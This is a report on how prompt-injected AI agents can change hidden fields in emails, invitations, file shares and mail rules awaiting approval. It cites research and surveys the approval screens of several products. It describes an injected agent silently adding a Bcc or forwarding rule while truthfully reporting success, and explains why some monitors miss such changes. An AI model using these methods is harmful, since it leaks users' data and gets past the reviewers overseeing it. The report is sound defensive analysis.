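# Hidden recipients, sharing settings and other overlooked fields in messages that AI agents prepare for approval

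## Staged actions, injected instructions and the fields a reviewer may not see

An AI agent uses a language model to act on a person's behalf, for example by searching an inbox, reading documents, writing files and sending messages. Many agents ask a person for approval before taking a step with outside consequences. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval at run time. A person approving an email naturally looks for the right recipient, the right attachment and a sensible covering note. But emails, calendar invitations and file shares also have fields that determine who else gets a copy, where replies go and who can open a file. An attacker who can influence the agent may change one of these fields and leave the visible message alone.

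### One request, step by step

When a user asks an agent to "email this report to my boss", the agent finds the file, looks up the boss's address and composes a tool call. A tool call is a structured request to another program, made up of a tool name and named arguments such as to, bcc and body. The user specified only the recipient and the attachment, leaving the agent to write the subject line and keep the blind-copy (bcc) field empty.

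Another program receives the language model's call and sends the email. Often this is an MCP server, which offers tools to an AI agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. Other agents work through a browser. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the agent mode of ChatGPT Atlas as viewing webpages, clicking and typing just as the user would. It would therefore fill in the mail program's own compose window. The email has the same fields either way.

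A staged action is an email, invitation, share or settings change that an agent has prepared and that takes effect only when a person commits it. The person accepts or refuses it on an approval screen, which may be a dialog, card or draft view. The source of the text on that screen matters a good deal. A narrated summary is a description of the pending action that the agent itself writes, such as "Sending the report to your boss". A trusted card is an approval screen that software outside the agent builds from the exact arguments that will execute. Kodathala and colleagues tested one of the designs in between, which borrows from bank transaction signing and shows the payee and the amount but hides every other argument.

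Two more terms describe what happens after the person approves an action. Binding is a guarantee that the action executed is identical to the action approved. Kodathala and colleagues take as their model European payment rules, under which the payer sees the amount and payee, and the code they enter becomes invalid if either changes. A standing permission is an approval that covers later actions of the same kind without asking again. It saves the user many clicks, but nobody may look at the particular email in which a field changed.

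In this report, a metadata field is any part of a staged action, other than its visible text, that determines who receives it, who can open it or what it reveals. A blind-copy address is a metadata field whether or not a given screen displays it, because the definition depends on what the field does.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text planted in content an AI system reads, which the system follows as if it were an instruction from its user. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, dates the term to 2022 in his 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In his example, a job candidate hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring system to approve it, and the system does. The candidate had no access to the system and only had to write something it would later read. Likewise, anyone who can get a message into an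 inbox can plant instructions for an agent that handles the mail there. An injected agent is one acting wholly or partly on instructions that reached it this way. In the cases below, the agent also does what its user asked.

Prompt injection is hard to eliminate because a language model predicts the next piece of text from all the text before it, and nothing in that process marks some of the text as instructions and the rest as data. Databases had a similar flaw, SQL injection, which programmers can prevent by keeping commands and data apart. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever be fixed as completely, and advises designers to limit what a misled system can do. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that OpenAI expects some of these attacks on AI browsers to persist. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection*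 (2026) breaks an attack into a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. For the boss's report, the source could be any message the agent reads during the task, and the sink is the send tool with its recipient arguments. According to OpenAI, most attacks it knows of fail because the model refuses; when ChatGPT does go along with one and a safeguard detects that information would be sent out, the safeguard either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks them to confirm.

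### One changed argument

That confirmation works best when the request looks strange. If the planted text tells the agent to send the report to an outsider instead of the boss, the boss receives nothing and asks about it, and the user finds out. If the text has the agent add the outsider as a blind copy, the boss still gets the report and the agent truthfully says it sent it, so nothing in the result prompts anyone to check.

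*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same case, with a supervisor instead of the boss, in classifying prompt injections along nine dimensions. One dimension separates attacks that change which actions the agent takes from those that change only the arguments or the output. Another separates attacks that disrupt the user's task from those that preserve it. An added blind copy changes only an argument and preserves the task. A monitor that compares the agent's actions with its plan finds one email, as expected, and a monitor that checks the outcome finds that the supervisor has the report. Only a check on the arguments would detect the extra address.

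Instead of blind-copying the outsider, an injected agent could send the boss a clean message and then email the outsider separately. That would also preserve the user's task, but it adds an action, and an agent that asks before every email would have to ask about the second one. A blind copy needs no second request because it is part of an email the user is already waiting to approve.

Chang and colleagues use six publicly documented attacks as case studies, and only one of them both preserves the task and leaves the agent's actions unchanged. That attack planted a lasting instruction in the memory of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which altered later responses and did not involve a recipient. They chose the six for their variety, so the count does not indicate how often such attacks happen.

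*On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on whether agents go along with small changes. It reports tests of seven models with injections that stay close to the user's request. In one banking task, the user wants a recurring payment of 50.0 on the first of April, and the injections keep the payee but change the amount to 51.0 or shift the date by a day. The comparison attack on the same task tries to change the user's password. Each attack type had three tries per sample. On AgentDojo, a widely used test environment for tool-using agents, attempts to induce an incorrect version of the task succeeded on 7.5% to 32.4% of samples, depending on the model, compared with 1.5% to 5.9% for the unrelated attacks.

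An extra recipient is probably closer to what Gong and colleagues count as a harmful target than to a payment that is a day late. Attacks with harmful targets succeeded less often, on 2.8% to 12.8% of samples, but still more often than unrelated attacks for every model. This gap should be read with care because a close attack usually counted as a success once the agent issued the matching call, while an unrelated one had to change the state of the test environment. Some close attacks also picked a different tool or object and left the form of the arguments unchanged. Gong and colleagues say the comparison does not establish that an attacker with a fixed goal would do better by staying near the user's task.

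*Readable Before Actionable* (2026) tests the copying step alone. It pairs a harmless request with a tool result that contains an adversarial argument, across six tools including email and calendar, and counts the attack as successful when the model puts that argument into its own tool call. The attack succeeded 88.2% of the time, and 12.4% of the time after the researchers intervened on the model's internal activations. The gap between 88.2% and the figures from Gong and colleagues suggests that the success rate depends heavily on the model and the set-up. Neither result gives a rate for any particular mail assistant.

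A screen that displayed every argument of a proposed call would give the reviewer all the evidence needed to spot an added address. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes local violations, which are evident from the call and its arguments, from cumulative ones, which can be recognised only in light of earlier steps. A blind copy to an outsider is a local violation. In the paper's example of a cumulative violation, an injected agent prepares to send a file to an approved auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all in order, but the agent built the file from raw invoice rows that the user had said to keep back. Comments or old text left inside an attachment are closer to this second case, because the call carries the attachment but does not show its contents.

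### Where a field can change

In the cases so far, the agent makes the change while composing the action, and this is where an approval screen can help most. In an example from Kodathala and colleagues, the agent prepares to send a report to the boss, with a blind copy to an address the attacker controls. The agent's summary is accurate except that it omits the blind copy, so a reviewer who reads only the summary sees nothing to object to. The trusted card for the same call names both recipients in its title and gives the number of recipients in a separate warning line.

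A tool server can also make the change after the agent calls it. An MCP server runs its own code on the arguments it receives, and that code can add a recipient, as the postmark-mcp package did in 2025. This doesn't require prompt injection. An approval card based on the agent's call would show the call accurately but leave out the recipient the server adds later. Binding helps only if it extends to the program that sends the email. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* lists care with MCP tool calling among its main considerations for developers, and *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that an agent's exposure grows as it gains access to more tools and outside data.

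An action can also be changed while it waits to run. A draft sits in a mailbox, or a paused agent sits in a database with its pending call, and anyone who can write to that store can edit the action after the person has reviewed it. The closest measurements cover paused agents, so they apply to mail drafts only by analogy. Kodathala and colleagues examined the software frameworks on which developers build agents, and in eight they could test whether the approved call was the one that ran. In four of these, the call could be changed after approval by someone able to resume the paused run, by a later piece of code or by a stored message history. Three resisted such changes. The eighth resisted changes made through its normal interface, but not changes made by a party with write access to its stored sessions. The tests were local, used each framework's documented approval feature and found gaps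 in the default behavior. A careful developer can close several of them. Hossain and colleagues propose checking again if the arguments change after review, which would apply to both paused agents and mail drafts.

An approval screen can therefore reveal only changes made before the software draws it, and only in the fields it displays. Even a well-designed screen cannot reveal an edit made to the draft a minute after the person approves it.

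### Metadata as input and as output

Writing on prompt injection also uses "metadata" in another sense, to mean a place to hide instructions. An attacker can put text in a webpage comment or a file's properties, where the agent reads it and the person does not. Chang and colleagues describe an attack in which invisible characters in an otherwise legitimate instruction file directed Claude to run a command. They call such text hidden when the agent receives it but the person's view omits it, and they note that metadata is not inherently hidden, since some views display it.

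All of that is input to the agent, whereas the subject here is its output, the fields it writes into the action it prepares. Both can occur in one calendar system. For example, the description of an incoming invitation may contain planted text, and the invitation the agent then drafts may include a guest nobody asked for. The defences differ because exposing hidden input gives a person or a filter a chance to recognise the planted text, which may be disguised or in a language the reader does not know, while exposing the output fields lets a reviewer see the extra guest whatever the cause, including an ordinary mistake by the agent.

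### The fields and the evidence about them

The output fields fall into six groups.

- Copy fields in an email send the message to further people, and the blind-copy field does so without the other recipients' knowledge.
- Reply fields direct the answers to an address that may differ from the sender's.
- Guest fields in a calendar invitation decide who receives the event and the details in it.
- Sharing permissions on a file decide who can open it and what they can do with it.
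- Forwarding rules and similar mailbox settings pass on future mail, so one approval can go on having effects for months.
- Document metadata travels inside a file and can reveal authors, comments or earlier text.

Different kinds of evidence about these fields can settle different questions. Technical specifications define what a field does, though an application may display it differently or not at all. Product documentation describes the screens, at least for the version it covers. Incident and vulnerability reports establish which fields someone has altered or shown can be altered. These reports include only what somebody noticed, and a blind copy is designed to go unnoticed, so a short list of known cases is weak evidence that the attack is rare.

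Tests that use language models as the approvers allow tight control over what the reviewer sees. Kodathala and colleagues, who ran one such test, state that it is not evidence of how often people catch these attacks. Studies with people address that question, but they are fewer and smaller. The one by Hossain and colleagues had 80 unpaid volunteers, who each made 12 decisions.

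## What each field does in email, calendars, files and mail rules

All these fields have ordinary uses. Companies blind-copy an archive address, assistants direct replies to a shared mailbox, and people on leave forward their mail. A tool call that fills in one of these fields is well formed, and the receiving program will normally carry it out without a warning.

### Email: copies and the delivery list

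*Internet Message Format* (RFC 5322; Resnick, 2008) defines three destination fields. The To field lists the primary recipients. The Cc field lists others who are to receive the message, though its content may not be directed at them. The Bcc field lists recipients whose addresses the other recipients are not to see. All three fields are optional and take addresses in the same form, and everyone listed in any of them gets the message.

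These fields belong to the header, the block of labelled lines at the top of a message. *SMTP* (Klensin, 2008), the specification also known as RFC 5321, describes how mail servers pass messages to one another. It divides each message into an envelope, which carries a return address and the delivery addresses, and content, which consists of the header and the body. The sending program issues a delivery command for each recipient before it transmits the content. Under the specification, servers must not use the header fields to work out the final route.

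A blind copy depends on this separation. Klensin recommends that a mail program supply the envelope itself. If it supplies only a header, the server should copy every To, Cc and Bcc address into a delivery command and then delete the Bcc line. For the report to the boss, the envelope would list the boss and the outsider, but the header sent with the message would list only the boss. No setting in the boss's mail program could reveal the outsider's address, because the boss's copy doesn't contain it.

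Resnick also allows a program to send the blind recipients a separate copy that still has a Bcc line, or to send everyone an empty Bcc line, which discloses that somebody received a blind copy without naming them. Resnick warns that a blind recipient who doesn't realise they were blind-copied may reply to everyone and reveal that they received the message, though an attacker presumably wouldn't reply.

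The sender can find a hidden recipient more easily than the other recipients can, because Gmail and Outlook keep the Bcc line in the sender's Sent copy. But some programs leave no such record. Microsoft Graph, the interface other programs use to reach Outlook mail, calendars and files, has a setting in its send request that stops the server from saving a Sent copy. A program that connects directly to a mail server can also put an address only in the envelope. Crocker notes in RFC 9228, a later experimental specification, that the delivery address may differ from every address in the header. Gmail's own interface takes the recipients from the To, Cc and Bcc lines, so those three lists are complete when the message is sent. If a tool builds its own envelope, an approval screen based on the header could omit a recipient.

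The number of entries in a field may differ from the number of people who will receive the message. Resnick's format allows a named group in the To field, and one of the examples has a single group containing three addresses. A mailing-list address expands only after the message reaches the list's server, so nobody can tell from the message who will read it.

A user can't prevent blind copies by granting an agent narrower permissions. Google offers connected apps one permission to send email, another to manage drafts and send, and a broader one to read, compose and send. Any of these lets the app fill in the Bcc field. According to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT connects two Google accounts, write access included* (2026), ChatGPT requests the broad one, called gmail.modify.

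Both specifications date from 2008 but remain the published versions. In spring 2026, the IETF, which maintains internet standards, listed successors to both in the queue for publication on its status page *Revision of core Email specifications (emailcore)*.

### Email: the reply address

Resnick defines Reply-To as the address or addresses where a message's author suggests sending replies. If the field is absent, replies go to the From address by default. In one of the specification's examples, Mary writes from one account and puts her personal account in Reply-To, so John's reply goes there.

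Changing Reply-To doesn't affect who receives the message, because the field isn't part of the envelope that mail servers use for delivery. If an injected agent changes it on the email to the boss, the boss still gets the report, and the attacker gets nothing until the boss replies. Most mail programs quote the earlier message in a reply but drop its attachments, so the attacker would probably receive the boss's comments and the covering note without the report. If the attacker writes back, the conversation can continue without the user.

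Unlike a blind copy, a diverted reply leaves a sign, because the user is waiting for an answer that never comes. That sign disappears if the Reply-To field lists the user's address alongside the attacker's, which Resnick's definition permits. The boss could also notice the attacker's address in the To line of the reply, but the format allows a free-text name in front of any address, and some mail programs display only the name.

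Error reports, such as a notice that a mailbox does not exist, go to the return address on the envelope, not to the Reply-To address. Resnick leaves it to each mail program whether "reply to all" also includes the original To and Cc addresses when a Reply-To is present, so other recipients may not see the boss's answer.

Gmail can also store a reply address in the account settings for each address a user sends from, and it then adds the reply address to every message sent from that address. An agent that changed this setting once would divert replies to later emails, including those the user writes by hand.

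### Calendar events and invitations

In both Google Calendar and Microsoft Graph, an event has a list of attendees identified by email address. Attendees can see the title, time, place, description and any video-meeting link. Attached files keep their own permissions, so a new guest may not be able to open them. Adding someone to a weekly series also gives them access to each later meeting, or 52 in a year.

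Guests at a calendar event can normally see who else has been invited. Google Calendar has a setting that hides the guest list from guests, and Microsoft Graph has one that lets each attendee see only their own name. When either is on, an extra attendee is much like a blind-copied recipient, because the organiser can find the address in the event but the other guests cannot.

An event's visibility setting is easy to misread. In Google Calendar, everyone who can read the calendar can see a public event's details, while only attendees and people who can edit the calendar can see a private event's details. Microsoft Graph has a similar field called sensitivity, with the values normal, personal, private and confidential. An outsider on the guest list can still see the details of a private event. An agent could also change a private event to public without adding a guest, and a reviewer who checked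 only the guest list would miss the change. The harm would depend on who can already read the calendar, which might be two colleagues or anyone on the internet.

Google's guest rights let attendees invite others by default, but not modify the event. An extra guest can therefore bring in more people unless the organiser has turned off the right to invite. If an agent turns on the right to modify, the guest can also rewrite the description or replace the meeting link that everyone else will click. Graph has no equivalent right to modify the organiser's event, but attendees can usually forward the invitation. When someone forwards it from a Microsoft 365 mailbox, the server notifies the organiser and adds the new person to the organiser's copy of the event.

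With Google's sendUpdates setting, a program can ask Google to email all guests about a change, only guests who do not use Google Calendar, or none of them. The setting is part of the request and is not stored in the event, so somebody who opens the event a week later can see the extra guest but not whether the agent suppressed the notice. Google warns that some emails may still go out, and that suppressing them can stop an event from reaching other calendar systems. Graph has no such setting when a program creates an event with attendees, and its server sends the invitations. If a later request changes only the attendee list, the server contacts only the attendees affected. Under either system, existing guests may not be told about a new one.

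Notebookcheck reports that ChatGPT requests the calendar.events permission, which covers events and all the fields above. Sharing an entire calendar requires a different Google permission. It gives more access than inviting a guest to an event, because the new reader gains access to past and future events.

### File sharing

When someone shares a file in Google Drive, Drive adds a permission record that specifies whether the recipient is one user, a group, everyone in a domain, or anyone. If the recipient is a domain or anyone, another setting determines whether people can find the file by searching or need its link. Group access depends on current membership, so whoever manages the group can give more people access after the approval without changing the file's permissions.

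The record also includes a role. A reader can open the file, a commenter can also comment, and a writer can edit. An owner has full control, and shared drives have two further roles for managing content and members. Roles also differ in what they let people see. In Google Docs, a person needs edit access to browse the version history. Making the boss a writer instead of a reader could therefore reveal paragraphs that the user deleted last month, even though the list of recipients is exactly what the user asked for.

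The link setting can also go unnoticed when the task otherwise succeeds. If the user asks the agent to share a file with the boss and send the link, the link works for the boss whether the agent grants access to the boss alone or to anyone with the link. Under the second setting, an attacker still needs the file's address to open it. But a Drive file generally keeps the same address when its permissions change, so an attacker who has an old link could use it again.

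By default, Drive emails a notice to a person or group given access to a file. A program can switch this off except when it transfers ownership, and Drive sends no notice for domain-wide or open access. The notice goes to the person who gains access, so it would do little to warn the user if that person were the attacker. Google sends it from its own address, so the user's Sent folder contains no record of the share.

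Another setting lets editors change a file's permissions, and it is normally on by default for files outside shared drives. An unwanted editor can then add other people, who keep their access even if that editor is removed. Drive also applies a shared folder's permissions to the files inside it, including files the user adds later.

SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's file services, rely more on links. A program that requests a link through Graph sets whether it allows viewing or editing, and whether it works for anyone, for people in the organisation or only for specified people. It can also set an expiry date. If a link works for anyone, whoever obtains it can use it without signing in. A separate request grants named people access and sets their role and whether they are sent an invitation. If no invitation is sent, they gain access without being notified. Whether editors can reshare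 a file depends largely on the settings of the site that holds it, where the owners can restrict sharing to themselves. Administrators can restrict external sharing on both companies' services.

OpenAI's help article on its Google apps lists sharing among the actions ChatGPT can take in Drive, along with creating, updating, moving, copying and deleting files. Workspace administrators can disable individual actions. Disconnecting the Drive account ends ChatGPT's access through that connection, but OpenAI says this does not change the original files. A permission the agent has already granted to someone else would stay in place.

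### Filters, forwarding and redirecting

A mail rule acts on messages that have not arrived yet. A Gmail filter has criteria, such as the sender or subject, and actions for matching messages. The actions include adding labels, removing labels and forwarding, according to Nylas, a company that sells email tools to developers. Removing the inbox label takes a message out of the view that most people check, and the sample code in Google's *Manage Gmail filters* does this to all mail from one sender. A filter that both forwarded a message and removed its inbox label could leave the user unaware that the message had arrived.

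Gmail can also forward all incoming mail, and the user can choose what happens to the originals. The example in Google's *Managing Forwarding* moves each forwarded message to the trash, which suits someone who has moved to another account. An attacker's forwarding would be harder to detect if it left the originals in place, because the user would notice an empty inbox fairly soon.

Gmail forwards mail only to addresses on the account's list of forwarding addresses. If Gmail requires verification for a new address, it marks the address as pending and sends a message there, and the address's owner must confirm before forwarding begins. This protects strangers from receiving large amounts of someone else's mail, but it protects the mailbox's owner much less, because an attacker who controls the target address can confirm it.

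Google's limits on connected apps are a stronger barrier. According to Google's *Method* page for creating a forwarding address, only a service account with domain-wide authority can add one. This is a program that an administrator has authorised to act for users across an organisation. CData, which makes software connectors, documents the same restriction for turning on account-wide forwarding. Creating a filter requires only gmail.settings.basic, a permission that an individual user can grant. An app with that permission could create a filter that forwards mail to an address already on the account's list of forwarding addresses, such as the user's old personal account, but could not add an attacker's address to the list. ChatGPT's gmail.modify permission does not let it create filters.

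An agent's tool list can include a tool that Google would block. Glama, a directory of MCP servers, lists a third-party Gmail server with a tool for account-wide forwarding. Its three arguments set whether forwarding is on, the target address and what happens to the original message. Google should reject the call if the administrator hasn't granted access, even if the user approved it.

None of this constrains an agent that works through a browser, because it uses the same settings page as the user. An ordinary account holder can add a forwarding address there. The remaining obstacles are the target's confirmation and any identity check by Google.

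Exchange, Microsoft's mail system, can forward mail through a mailbox setting or through inbox rules. Microsoft's *1.1 Glossary* describes the first, recipient forwarding, which sends a mailbox's messages to a different address, with or without leaving a copy in the original mailbox. Inbox rules act on selected messages, which they can forward, forward as an attachment or redirect, and can also mark as read or delete. A forwarded message arrives as a new one from the user's mailbox, while a redirected message keeps its original sender. If the new recipient answers a redirected message, the reply goes to that sender, and the user may never learn of the exchange.

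An app needs the MailboxSettings.ReadWrite permission to create inbox rules through Microsoft Graph. This permission does not let the app send mail directly, but it does let the app create rules that forward or redirect mail. A user who grants it so that an app can set their working hours therefore also lets the app create such rules, which the permission's name does not suggest. Exchange does not ask the recipient of forwarded or redirected mail to confirm, although an organisation's policy may block automatic forwarding to outside addresses.

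Rules and forwarding generally apply only to messages that arrive after they are set up. Claremont School's *How to create filters in Gmail* notes that a forwarding filter affects only new messages, and that it catches a later reply only if the reply meets the same criteria. A delegate, by contrast, can open the mailbox and read the messages already there. Google reserves adding a delegate for administrators' programs too.

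### Document metadata

An attachment can reveal information that isn't in the email or on the printed page. Word, Excel and PowerPoint files have standard properties for the author, the last person to edit the file, and the dates it was created and modified. They may also record a company, a manager and the total editing time. These properties can show, for example, that a consultant wrote a report that went out under a director's name. An organisation or its software can also add custom properties, each with a name and a value, such as a client number or a project's code name. A recipient can usually read all of these in the file's properties window.

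Comments and tracked changes can reveal more because they contain text. When someone deletes a sentence in Word with change tracking on, the sentence stays in the file, with the editor's name and the time, until somebody accepts the deletion. Switching to a view without markup hides the sentence on that screen but doesn't remove it from the file. If a supplier raises a price from 50,000 to 65,000 with tracking on and then sends the document, the recipient also gets the old price. Spreadsheets can contain hidden rows and sheets, and presentations can contain speaker notes.

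Phones can record a photo's latitude and longitude in the image file, usually along with the time and the device model. One second of latitude is about 31 metres, and phones often record fractions of a second, so a photo of a whiteboard can reveal which building the whiteboard is in. Many social networks strip this information from uploads, but email generally delivers an attached file unchanged.

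If a folder holds both a finished PDF and the Word draft with its tracked changes, either could be "the report", and an agent could attach the wrong one even without a prompt injection. Converting the draft to PDF removes much of the editing history, but a PDF has its own author and title properties, and Word can include visible comments in the exported pages. Office's Document Inspector finds and removes many kinds of hidden content if someone runs it before the file is sent.

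Metadata in a file doesn't add recipients, but its effect depends on who is in the address fields. The same draft may be harmless if it goes to the boss but damaging if it goes to a customer.

### How much one approval can expose

A user who approves a blind copy on the boss's report exposes one message. If the user instead approves a rule that forwards everything from a mailbox receiving 60 messages a day, that single approval exposes 1,800 messages in 30 days.

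The number of messages a forwarding rule exposes is the daily volume times the share of messages that match the rule times the number of days until someone removes it. A filter that catches one message in 20 would expose 90 in the same 30 days. If the user found and removed the all-mail rule after a week, it would have exposed 420. Finding a rule early therefore limits the damage, but by the time someone finds a blind copy the next morning, that message has already been exposed.

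The message count is a crude measure of harm, because one email can quote a year of negotiations and many of the 1,800 messages may be newsletters. A forwarding rule also helps an attacker because it runs on the mail server without the agent, and it keeps running after the user disconnects the agent from the account. An injected agent with a standing permission could blind-copy many emails too, but it would have to follow the planted text each time.

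In the table, undoing a change means ending access from then on. It does not retrieve anything that somebody has already read or copied.

| Field | Who gains access | How long the effect lasts | Who can see it afterwards | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind copy (Bcc) | The added address | One message, which the recipient can keep | The sender, if the Sent copy exists and includes the field; not the other recipients | No, once an outside server has delivered it |
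| Reply address (Reply-To) | Whoever holds the reply address, once someone answers | As long as people reply to that message; indefinitely if stored in account settings | The sender in the message details; the person replying, in the To line | Not for messages already sent, though the user can warn recipients; a stored address can be changed |
| Extra calendar guest | The guest, and anyone the guest may invite | Until removal, including later meetings in a series | The organiser; other guests unless the list is hidden | Yes, but the guest may keep the invitation email |
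| Event visibility | Everyone who can already read the calendar | Until someone changes it back | Anyone who opens the event's settings | Yes |
| File shared with a person, group or domain | Those named, including later members of a group or domain | Until removal or expiry | People who can view the file's sharing settings | Yes, except for downloaded copies and people whom an editor added separately |
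| Open link to a file | Anyone who obtains the link | Until someone restricts the link or it expires | People who can view the file's sharing settings | Yes, except for downloaded copies |
| Filter or inbox rule that forwards | The target address, for matching mail | Every new match until removal | The mailbox's owner in the rule settings, and usually administrators | Yes, for future mail |
| Account-wide forwarding | The target address, for all new mail | Until someone turns it off | The mailbox's owner in the forwarding settings, and usually administrators | Yes, for future mail |
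| Document metadata | Everyone who receives the file | As long as any copy exists | Anyone with a copy who inspects it | Only before sending |

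## What approval screens show: product documentation and inspection

Anthropic and OpenAI explain at length when Claude and ChatGPT ask for approval, but their help pages seldom list the fields that the user then sees. A few journalists have tried the feature and described the screens, but they were testing whether it worked, and none reports checking for a second recipient.

Companies also change these screens without notice, so each observation needs a date. OpenAI's help pages give only relative dates, such as "Updated: 3 days ago", and Anthropic's often give none. This report can therefore date the contents of both companies' help pages only to autumn 2026.

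### Claude

Claude, Anthropic's assistant, reaches outside services through what the company calls connectors. Android Authority's *Claude can now do almost anything you want in Gmail* (2026) reported on August 19 that Claude could now send Gmail messages and manage Google Drive files. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude asks for approval by default before it sends, replies to or forwards an email, and before it shares, moves or trashes a Drive file. The Google Calendar entries cover creating events and managing attendee lists but don't mention approval. A later general statement that each action requires explicit approval by default presumably applies to them.

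Anthropic doesn't describe the prompt itself, so readers can't tell from the article whether it displays the Cc and Bcc addresses of an email, the guest rights of an event, or the role and link setting of a file share. Tom's Guide's *Claude can now send Gmail emails* repeats the defaults and doesn't describe the prompt either. Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you* comes a little closer, explaining that Claude tells the user what a drafted reply says, and the user can then send it from Gmail or have Claude send it. Claude's description is a summary, so opening the draft itself in Gmail is a better check.

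Amplemarket (2026) makes sales tools that connect to Claude. According to its help page in July 2026, the approval prompt appears in the chat, and Claude blocks the action if the user misses the prompt, closes it or lets it time out. Overlooking or closing the prompt is therefore harmless, unlike quickly clicking "Allow".

Some actions never reach an approval prompt. Anthropic's *Use connectors to extend Claude's capabilities* explains that users can set each tool to "always allow", "needs approval" or "blocked". Engadget reports that tools that write or delete start at "Needs approval". On Team and Enterprise plans, owners decide whether members can let these actions run without approval.

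What happens to a tool marked "Needs approval" also depends on Claude's mode, according to a third-party course page, *2.2 Modes and Governance*. In Manual mode Claude asks the user, in Auto mode Claude reviews the action for safety and decides for itself, and in Skip mode the action goes ahead. Anthropic's promise of approval by default therefore seems to hold only in Manual mode. If Claude's review missed an added recipient in Auto mode, the user would have no approval screen on which to notice it.

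Claude's browser extension asks for permission to act on a website, which may cover more than a single email. The user can approve one action or always allow actions on that site. On a webmail site, always allowing actions could let Claude send later emails to any recipient without asking again. The compose window is open in the browser, though, so an attentive user could read it.

On July 7, 2026, the Microsoft 365 connector gained tools for sending email, managing calendar events and updating mailbox settings, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). An administrator has to enable these tools. The release notes don't specify whether updating mailbox settings includes creating inbox rules that forward mail, or what a user would see before approving such a rule.

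### ChatGPT

ChatGPT began sending email through connected Gmail and Outlook accounts in June 2026, at first only on the web and for most paid plans. TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature* describes a dialog that explained the pending action and offered Allow and Deny. The reviewer had to click "Details" to read the exact email, but nothing in his account suggests that he had to do this before clicking Allow. He doesn't list the fields that "Details" revealed.

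iGeeksBlog's *I tried ChatGPT's new send email feature*, from the same month, describes a different screen. ChatGPT put the email in a writing block, an editable draft inside the chat, with a blank address box, the subject and the full body. The reviewer typed in the recipient herself. On the first send, a dialog showed what ChatGPT planned to send, and after that a Send button at the top of the block was usually enough.

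The writing block makes it harder for an injected agent to change the main recipient, because the person enters the address. It may not protect other fields. Neither reviewer mentions Cc, Bcc or Reply-To, which could mean that the screens left them out, that the fields were empty, or that the reviewers didn't think them worth reporting. ChatGPT couldn't attach files at the time, so neither screen showed attachments.

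OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes the approval card as "describing the app and the proposed action" and advises users to review the app, the account and the action before they approve. OpenAI's *Working with writing blocks and code blocks in ChatGPT* advises users to review the recipients and the message, and *Outlook Email and Calendar apps in ChatGPT* advises them to confirm the mailbox and the recipients. This advice implies that users can see recipients somewhere before sending, but it doesn't specify whether they see only the To field or the To, Cc and Bcc fields. Users who want to be sure can choose "Open in email" on a writing block and finish the draft in their mail program.

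The Outlook page also shows that when ChatGPT sends from a shared mailbox, Microsoft's permissions determine whether the email goes out as that mailbox or on its behalf. A card that named only the connected account would leave the user unsure which sender the recipients will see in the From field.

OpenAI doesn't promise an approval card for every change. By default, ChatGPT approves low-risk actions automatically, while higher-risk ones may need confirmation or fail. OpenAI lists sending an email or invitation and changing sharing settings among the actions that may need additional review. Some users with personal accounts can also choose "Always allow", which gives standing permission, but members of managed workspaces can't choose it for these actions.

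A user may also see a card long after setting up the task. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* explains that a new Gmail message can start a task automatically, and that the task pauses when an action needs approval. That message could itself contain the planted text. Because the user hasn't just made a request, they may not remember which recipients to expect.

### Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Mistral

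In June 2026, TechRadar's reviewer also asked Google's Gemini to send an email. Gemini replied that it couldn't send messages directly or access his accounts to do so. A chatbot's description of its own abilities is weak evidence, and this reply didn't cover invitations or file shares. If Gemini only drafts the text, the person fills in the address fields, and the mail program's compose window serves as the approval screen.

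In Outlook in 2025, Microsoft Copilot similarly wrote text into the compose window, and the user pressed Send. This comparison has no documentation of what Copilot displays in features that send, invite or share on the user's behalf.

According to *Safety and approvals*, from the French company Mistral, users of its agent product, Work, can expand any tool call to see the inputs, the outputs and whether the call is pending, has succeeded or has failed. An added Bcc argument should therefore be visible after a click. Mistral suggests using this view to check that Work chose the right service and data, but doesn't suggest checking for extra recipients.

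In the table, "absent" means that a source says the product lacked the field or action. A field that a source doesn't mention counts as undocumented.

| Product and date | Shown at once | Needs a click | Absent | Undocumented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude with Gmail, autumn 2026 | An approval prompt, by default | Nothing described | Nothing reported | Every message field |
| Claude with Calendar and Drive, autumn 2026 | An approval prompt, by default | Nothing described | Nothing reported | Guests, guest rights, file roles and link access |
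| ChatGPT email dialog, June 2026 | An explanation of the action | The exact email | Attachments | Whether "Details" includes Cc, Bcc and Reply-To |
| ChatGPT writing block, June 2026 | Address box, subject and body | Nothing described | Attachments | Cc, Bcc and Reply-To |
| ChatGPT with calendars and Drive, autumn 2026 | The app and the proposed action, if a card appears | Nothing described | Nothing reported | Guests, guest rights, file roles and link access |
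| Gemini, June 2026 | No send screen | Not applicable | Sending email, by Gemini's own account | Invitations and file shares |
| Microsoft Copilot drafting in Outlook, 2025 | Outlook's compose window | Depends on Outlook's layout | No separate approval card | Newer features that act for the user |
| Mistral Work, autumn 2026 | An entry for the tool call | The inputs passed | Nothing reported | Which inputs appear before the click |

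### Help pages that disagree

Anthropic's pages conflict on whether Claude can send email. The setup page for the Gmail connector still describes it as read-only and unable to create, send or modify messages, but the help-centre article explains how sending works. The release notes have entries up to November 12, 2026, but no August entry for Gmail sending. Someone who relied on the setup page or the release notes would have missed the change.

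OpenAI's labels also differ from page to page. One article lists "Always ask", "Allow read actions", "Allow low-risk actions" and "Allow all actions", while the guide for administrators lists "Always ask", "Any changes", "Important actions" and "Never ask". These could be settings for different kinds of account, or one page could be out of date.

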